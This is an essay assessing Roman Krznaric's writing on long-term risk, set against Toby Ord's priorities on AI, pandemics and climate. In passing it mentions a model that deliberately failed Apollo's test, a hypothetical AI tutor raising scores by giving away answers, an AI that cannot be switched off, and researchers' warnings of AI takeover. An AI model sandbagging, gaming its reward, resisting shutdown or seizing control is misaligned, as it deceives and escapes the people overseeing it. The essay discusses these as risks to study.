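He also borrows an argument from Janine Benyus, a founder of biomimicry (design that copies nature). She says that species that last for thousands of generations do so by taking care of the place that will take care of their offspring. From this he derives one-planet thriving, the goal he thinks should guide humanity. But most species that ever lived are extinct, and many died out because of events that no care for their habitat could have prevented, so such care is at best one of the conditions for lasting.

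Krznaric compares the Earth to a mountaineer's base camp, which climbers put in order before they try for the summit. He promises that once humanity uses one planet's worth of resources a year, he will be first in line to send his brain into space. This order of priorities makes sense for projects that can wait, but it helps less with AI and engineered pathogens, because companies and laboratories are developing them now and won't pause while humanity brings its resource use down.

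### Escape, split and fix

Krznaric distrusts three kinds of technological future. The first is techno-escape, the plan to survive by settling other planets. He objects that making Mars habitable could take centuries, if it is possible at all, and that the more people hope to leave, the less they will look after the Earth. He gives no evidence for the second point, but the first is enough, because if a self-sufficient settlement is centuries away, it offers no protection from the dangers on Ord's list, which covers only the next hundred years.

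Techno-split is the prospect of enhanced humans becoming separate from the rest of humanity through longer lives, implants or minds uploaded to computers. Krznaric follows the historian Yuval Noah Harari in fearing that the wealthy will be enhanced first, and will then treat everyone else as colonisers treated the colonised or as people treat animals. He isn't sure of this, and suspects that for the next couple of hundred years enhanced people will still fall in love and feel anxious, and others will recognise them as "we". He also calls many of these developments "pretty much inevitable", though he rejects the word "inevitable" when others apply it to climate collapse. Implants needn't be inevitable either, since governments could decide which enhancements to allow.

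Techno-fix is the belief that technology will let people carry on as they are. Krznaric's example is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate to cool the planet. Nobody can test it on another Earth first, and an experiment that stopped the Asian monsoon might kill billions. He invokes the precautionary principle, the rule in environmental law that uncertainty does not excuse running a grave risk, and says the present generation has no right to impose such a gamble on later ones.

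The same reasoning applies to an AI that people might not be able to switch off. There is no spare Earth on which to try that experiment either, and later generations would suffer the consequences. Krznaric could have made this argument for caution about AI in 2020 but did not, though he wrote about AI at length four years later.

Krznaric concludes that he prefers an economic revolution to a technological one. For pandemics, that is too sweeping. Ord recommends sequencing the genetic material in waste water to catch a new virus before anyone has symptoms, and cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. Both would work against natural and engineered germs, need little change in people's behaviour, and are of almost no use to an attacker. These technological fixes carry none of the risks of geoengineering, and a post-growth society would need them as much as any other.

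### Moorhouse's complaint and the replies to it

In his Goodreads review of *The Good Ancestor*, Moorhouse calls the book's discussion of new technology "surprisingly thin" and finds "near-zero interest" in space colonisation or transhumanism. Another Goodreads reviewer, Philip, accepts that climate change deserves a lot of space but feels that Krznaric often changed the subject from long-term thinking to environmental sustainability.

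Moorhouse's complaint that Krznaric lacks interest is a little unfair about space and transhumanism, which Krznaric has considered and rejected. The complaint is much stronger for AI and engineered pandemics, because Krznaric moves on from them without arguing that the danger is small.

Krznaric could reply that a collapse can be terrible without being permanent. A philosopher who cares about the next ten generations has good reason to fear a century of famine, even if humanity recovers from it. But this reply applies at least as well to nuclear war as to climate change, since a nuclear exchange could wreck civilisation in an afternoon and leave survivors. The reply therefore makes his silence about nuclear weapons harder to excuse.

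It also conflicts with his own argument from numbers. In the Long Now Foundation essay, he says that 6.75 trillion people will be born over the next 50,000 years if this century's birth rate continues, and asks how anyone could value their own wellbeing above theirs. Most of those people could still be born after a collapse and a recovery, but none would be born after extinction. If humanity would otherwise last that long, each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 67.5 billion lives, nearly nine times the world's population in 2020. Counting future people in this way leads towards Ord's priorities. To resist that, Krznaric would have to say that he owes more to people who will live than to people who might never exist. That is a respectable position, but he doesn't take it.

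Ord provides a better reply in *The Precipice*, where he distinguishes existential risks from risk factors, conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. His main example is war between great powers. Ecological stress could also act as a risk factor by setting states against each other over food and water and making them less willing to cooperate on anything else. If it raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add 1.3 percentage points to the total risk, more than six times what Ord assigns to environmental damage directly.

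Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right figure, or even whether the effect is always in that direction. A world in ecological crisis might build AI more recklessly, or it might be too poor to build it as quickly. The effect on pandemics is clearer, because a hungry and divided world would find it harder to detect an outbreak and share vaccines. To use this reply, Krznaric would also have to say more about AI and pathogens, since they would be part of why ecology matters.

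A more radical reply would reject Ord's method of estimating risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose lifespan figures Krznaric quotes, argue that the field relies on assumptions that are hard to justify and depart from good practice in disaster research and climate science. They warn that its recommendations could do harm, and they want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and let more people share in the judgement. This would suit Krznaric, who trusts citizens' assemblies more than experts with narrow interests. But he would have to stop quoting Ord's one-in-six estimate if the method behind it is unsound.

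## Did his view of AI and genetic engineering change after 2020?

Krznaric has written far more about both technologies since 2020, but his main worry is still who will own them and who will benefit. In *History for Tomorrow*, published in July 2024, he looks to roughly the last thousand years for help with ten present-day problems, and gives AI and genetic engineering a chapter each. The AI chapter, "Keeping the Machines Under Control" (pages 193–220), is 28 pages long, the longest of the ten, which average just under 24. "Managing the Genetic Revolution" (pages 150–172) is about as long as the chapters on fossil fuels, consumerism and water.

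Ecology still gets more space, with 69 pages in those last three chapters against 51 for AI and genetics, and a final chapter on civilisational breakdown adds 26 more. The chapter titles and subtitles mention wars only over water, and don't mention nuclear weapons or pandemics. Even so, the attention to AI and genetics is a large change from *The Good Ancestor*, where no chapter had AI or biotechnology in its title.

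Krznaric's method has also changed. In *Does History Have Lessons for the Future?*, the historian Peter McPhee explains that Krznaric searches the past more for social innovations that people could try again than for the causes of today's problems. McPhee admires the research but finds many of the examples too selective. For instance, Krznaric attributes Finland's equality to women's political participation and leaves out the country's forests and mines. Readers can correct for this on inequality by looking up the societies he omits, but not on AI, where he has to argue from an analogy because no society has yet lived with machines more intelligent than people.

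### AI and early capitalism

In *History for Tomorrow*, Krznaric asks how the origins of capitalism might "spark ideas for bringing AI under control". A blog review, *‘History for Tomorrow’ by Roman Krznaric* (2025), describes his two main cases. One is the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, which sold shares to the public and had the Dutch state's permission to raise armies and make treaties in Asia. The other is John Law, a Scottish financier who brought paper money to France in the 1710s and tied its value to shares in his own trading company. The shares rose about twentyfold, then crashed in 1720, and the paper money became worthless with them.

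Krznaric thinks that financial capitalism and AI both grow into a vast "supersystem", in which trouble in one part spreads to the others. Under Law's scheme, for example, people who had never bought a share found that their money no longer bought bread. Krznaric fears that AI will spread harm in the same way through fake information, mass unemployment and military use. He adds that neither system is sentient, though humans created both.

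In this argument, a supersystem gets out of control because nobody is in charge of the whole, even though people still make each decision. The dangers the blog review lists do not include extinction or an AI that pursues goals its makers never chose.

Krznaric's remark about sentience doesn't rule out that second danger. A chess program feels nothing, yet it plays to win and counters its opponent's moves. By his own account, capitalism has no feelings either and still got out of control.

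### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, made a starker version of the comparison before Krznaric did. He describes a machine that resists every attempt to control it and that its makers don't know how to stop, then reveals that he means the market. The comparison fits the pressure on AI companies well. A company that slows down to test its models may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, so the industry can be reckless without anyone intending it, even if cautious people work at every company.

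*History for Tomorrow* is less helpful on how AI systems work internally. *Why We Fear AI*, which also connects AI with capitalism, traces the apparent will of machines to their role as capital, meaning assets that have to produce a profit. But a change of owner wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because developers train a model instead of writing its goals line by line, and it may learn to pursue something nobody chose. In *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%*, Nisan Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, warns that the methods for making AI do what people want are unreliable, and that AI will probably become much more powerful before anyone fixes them.

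The model that deliberately failed Apollo's test made no one a profit by doing so. A workers' co-operative that trained a model with the same rewards would probably get the same behaviour.

The economist Maximilian Kasy takes a position close to Krznaric's. In its introduction to an interview with him, the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality in New York, says he shows that the only truly scary question about AI is who controls it. Yet Kasy defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises "some measurable reward", which creates a difficulty for his position, because people could choose an AI's aim democratically and still not get what they wanted. If a citizens' assembly wanted an AI tutor that helps children learn, engineers would have to turn that aim into something they can measure, such as test scores, and a capable enough system might raise the scores by giving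 away the answers.

The analogy also fails when applied to labour. O'Reilly notes that the market "still depends on its partnership with humans", and every company Krznaric discusses depended on them too. Sailors could mutiny and factory workers could strike, which forced owners to bargain. Many of the movements he admires, from slave revolts to trade unions, succeeded partly by withholding work that powerful people needed. If machines did most of that work, owners could ignore a strike. AI might therefore weaken the resistance that made capitalism more bearable.

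People may also have less time to bring AI under control. The Dutch East India Company lasted almost two centuries, and governments built up company law, central banks and labour law over an even longer period, often after a disaster. Krznaric's history shows that people can control a supersystem if they survive long enough to learn from its failures, but it gives no reason to think they will get as many attempts with AI.

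### Co-operative ownership

Krznaric looks for a remedy in early forms of shared ownership, such as co-operatives and mutual aid societies, whose members pooled money against illness or unemployment. This suits the danger of mass unemployment well, because people who owned a share of the machines would still have an income if machines replaced them at work.

Krznaric admits that it will be hard to change who owns the AI industry. The Rochdale Pioneers, who opened a co-operative shop in Lancashire in 1844, started with £28, while the leading AI companies spend billions on computing. IMD's *Will the AI revolution be democratized?* points out that a home-care co-operative can now write its own software, but only with a tool such as Claude Code, whose maker, Anthropic, has investment deals with Google and Amazon. Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito, whom the article quotes, want workers, communities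 and public institutions to own the whole infrastructure, "layer by layer, from the earth to the cloud". That would be a real alternative, but it would take far more public money than any co-operative movement has ever had.

A co-operative could instead download a publicly released model. This costs much less, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. Krznaric's remedy protects society against a monopoly by spreading AI widely, but it may increase the risk of misuse because more people would have access.

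Changing its legal form may not be enough to restrain even one company. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days. A co-operative whose members' incomes depended on its AI might find it just as hard to stop.

### Eugenics, polio and the common good

Krznaric calls the genetic revolution one of the rare turning points that change human history. He compares it to medieval alchemy and uses the history of eugenics as a warning. In the early twentieth century, judges at Better Babies contests at American fairs scored infants much as they scored livestock. The contests were part of the eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Nazi Germany made eugenics the basis of a racial state.

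His hopeful example is the American campaign against polio. The March of Dimes, a charity that raised small donations from millions of people, funded the research behind Jonas Salk's 1955 vaccine. Krznaric sees this as medical innovation for the common good, and contrasts it with the "Wild West" of commercial biotechnology in the United States. He fears that companies will take private control of people's biological data, as landowners once enclosed common land.

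Public purpose alone can't be what separates his two examples, Salk and the Better Babies contests, because eugenicists also claimed to serve the common good and governments did much of the worst harm. Consent is a better test, since eugenic laws forced people to be sterilised, whereas parents volunteered their children for the polio trials.

The polio campaign also shows why well-intentioned projects need safety checks. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, one of the vaccine's manufacturers, released batches containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten.

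Krznaric mentioned engineered pandemics only in passing in 2020, and they do not appear in the blog review's account of the chapter. They would complicate his case for keeping biological knowledge in common. Open data helps researchers looking for cures, but the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus could also help someone make it. A policy for the common good would have to keep some knowledge closed, and the history of enclosure offers little help in deciding what to restrict.

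### Bend or break

In the last chapter, "Averting Civilisational Breakdown", Krznaric keeps his 2020 idea that civilisations have a life cycle, and now adds that they usually take decades or centuries to end. This is more cautious than his earlier Breakdown pathway, in which collapse comes in the near term.

Instead of three pathways, he asks whether society will bend or break, and says it currently faces the break. Bending means adapting and transforming over time, which makes reform harder to dismiss. One of his examples is the Dutch response to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The government built a huge system of dams and barriers without abandoning capitalism or economic growth.

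In the chapter, Krznaric also tries to explain why some societies last, which he did not attempt with the pathways. He identifies three features that help: *asabiya*, the group solidarity that the Arab scholar Ibn Khaldun described in 1375; biophilia, a sense of care for the living world; and how societies respond to crises, including wars, disasters and revolutions. In a 2024 interview, The Great Simplification's *History for Tomorrow*, he also discussed inequality as a predictor of collapse. Researchers could look for all of these in the historical record, so this part of his theory is easier to test than the pathways.

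It is not so clear that they would help with dangerous technology. Krznaric recognises that solidarity thrives on competition between states, and that the ecological emergency has no outside enemy to unite against. With AI, governments can point to one by presenting it as a race against a rival. Stronger solidarity within each country could then speed up the race and make agreement between countries harder.

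People must also survive a crisis to learn from it. The Dutch could build their barriers because most of the country survived the flood. After an existential catastrophe nobody could do the same, so the precautions would have to come first. The conversion of American industry, Krznaric's wartime example, also began after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Krznaric gives nuclear war no sustained treatment in the new scheme. It is missing from the dangers in the blog review and from McPhee's summary of what Krznaric calls the "permacrisis", though McPhee's summary does include AI and eugenics. Krznaric comes closest to the subject when he raises concerns about military AI.

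### What he has said since the book

AI has not become a main theme of Krznaric's public work, despite the long chapter on it. His website lists 17 selected articles, talks and interviews connected with the book, and none has AI or genetics in its title. Two are about Edo Japan, whose people reused almost everything, and another is about the court that settles water disputes in Valencia, Spain. The description of his TED talk, *Lessons from history for a better future*, mentions Edo Japan and medieval Spain but not AI.

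When AI does come up, he usually warns against relying on technology. In RNZ's *How you can use the past to navigate the present* (2024), he complains that people look to technology to solve problems such as climate change and even "overzealous artificial intelligence".

His most recent statement on AI dates from 15 February 2026. In Ara's *It is very difficult to build collective movements without direct, face-to-face contact* (2026), he says that people cannot wait for AI to take care of inequality. He says AI may create wealth, but the people who accumulate it "certainly won't" share it fairly. He had the same fear about brain implants in 2020 and now applies it to the whole economy.

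He also tells the Catalan newspaper that "inevitable" is one of the most dangerous words in politics, because it persuades people that they cannot change the system. He made an exception for human enhancement in 2020. If he applied his warning about inevitability to AI, he could argue that governments can stop companies from building the most dangerous systems, which would go further than changing who owns them.

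Some AI researchers think the danger is much greater than Krznaric does. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned of a substantial chance of an AI takeover. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay by one of the researchers behind the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Its author thinks human extinction may be more likely than not, either suddenly through a rogue AI or through a slow loss of human influence. In both the slow version and Krznaric's supersystem, people could lose control without any machine rebelling, but Krznaric warns only of unemployment, false information and war.
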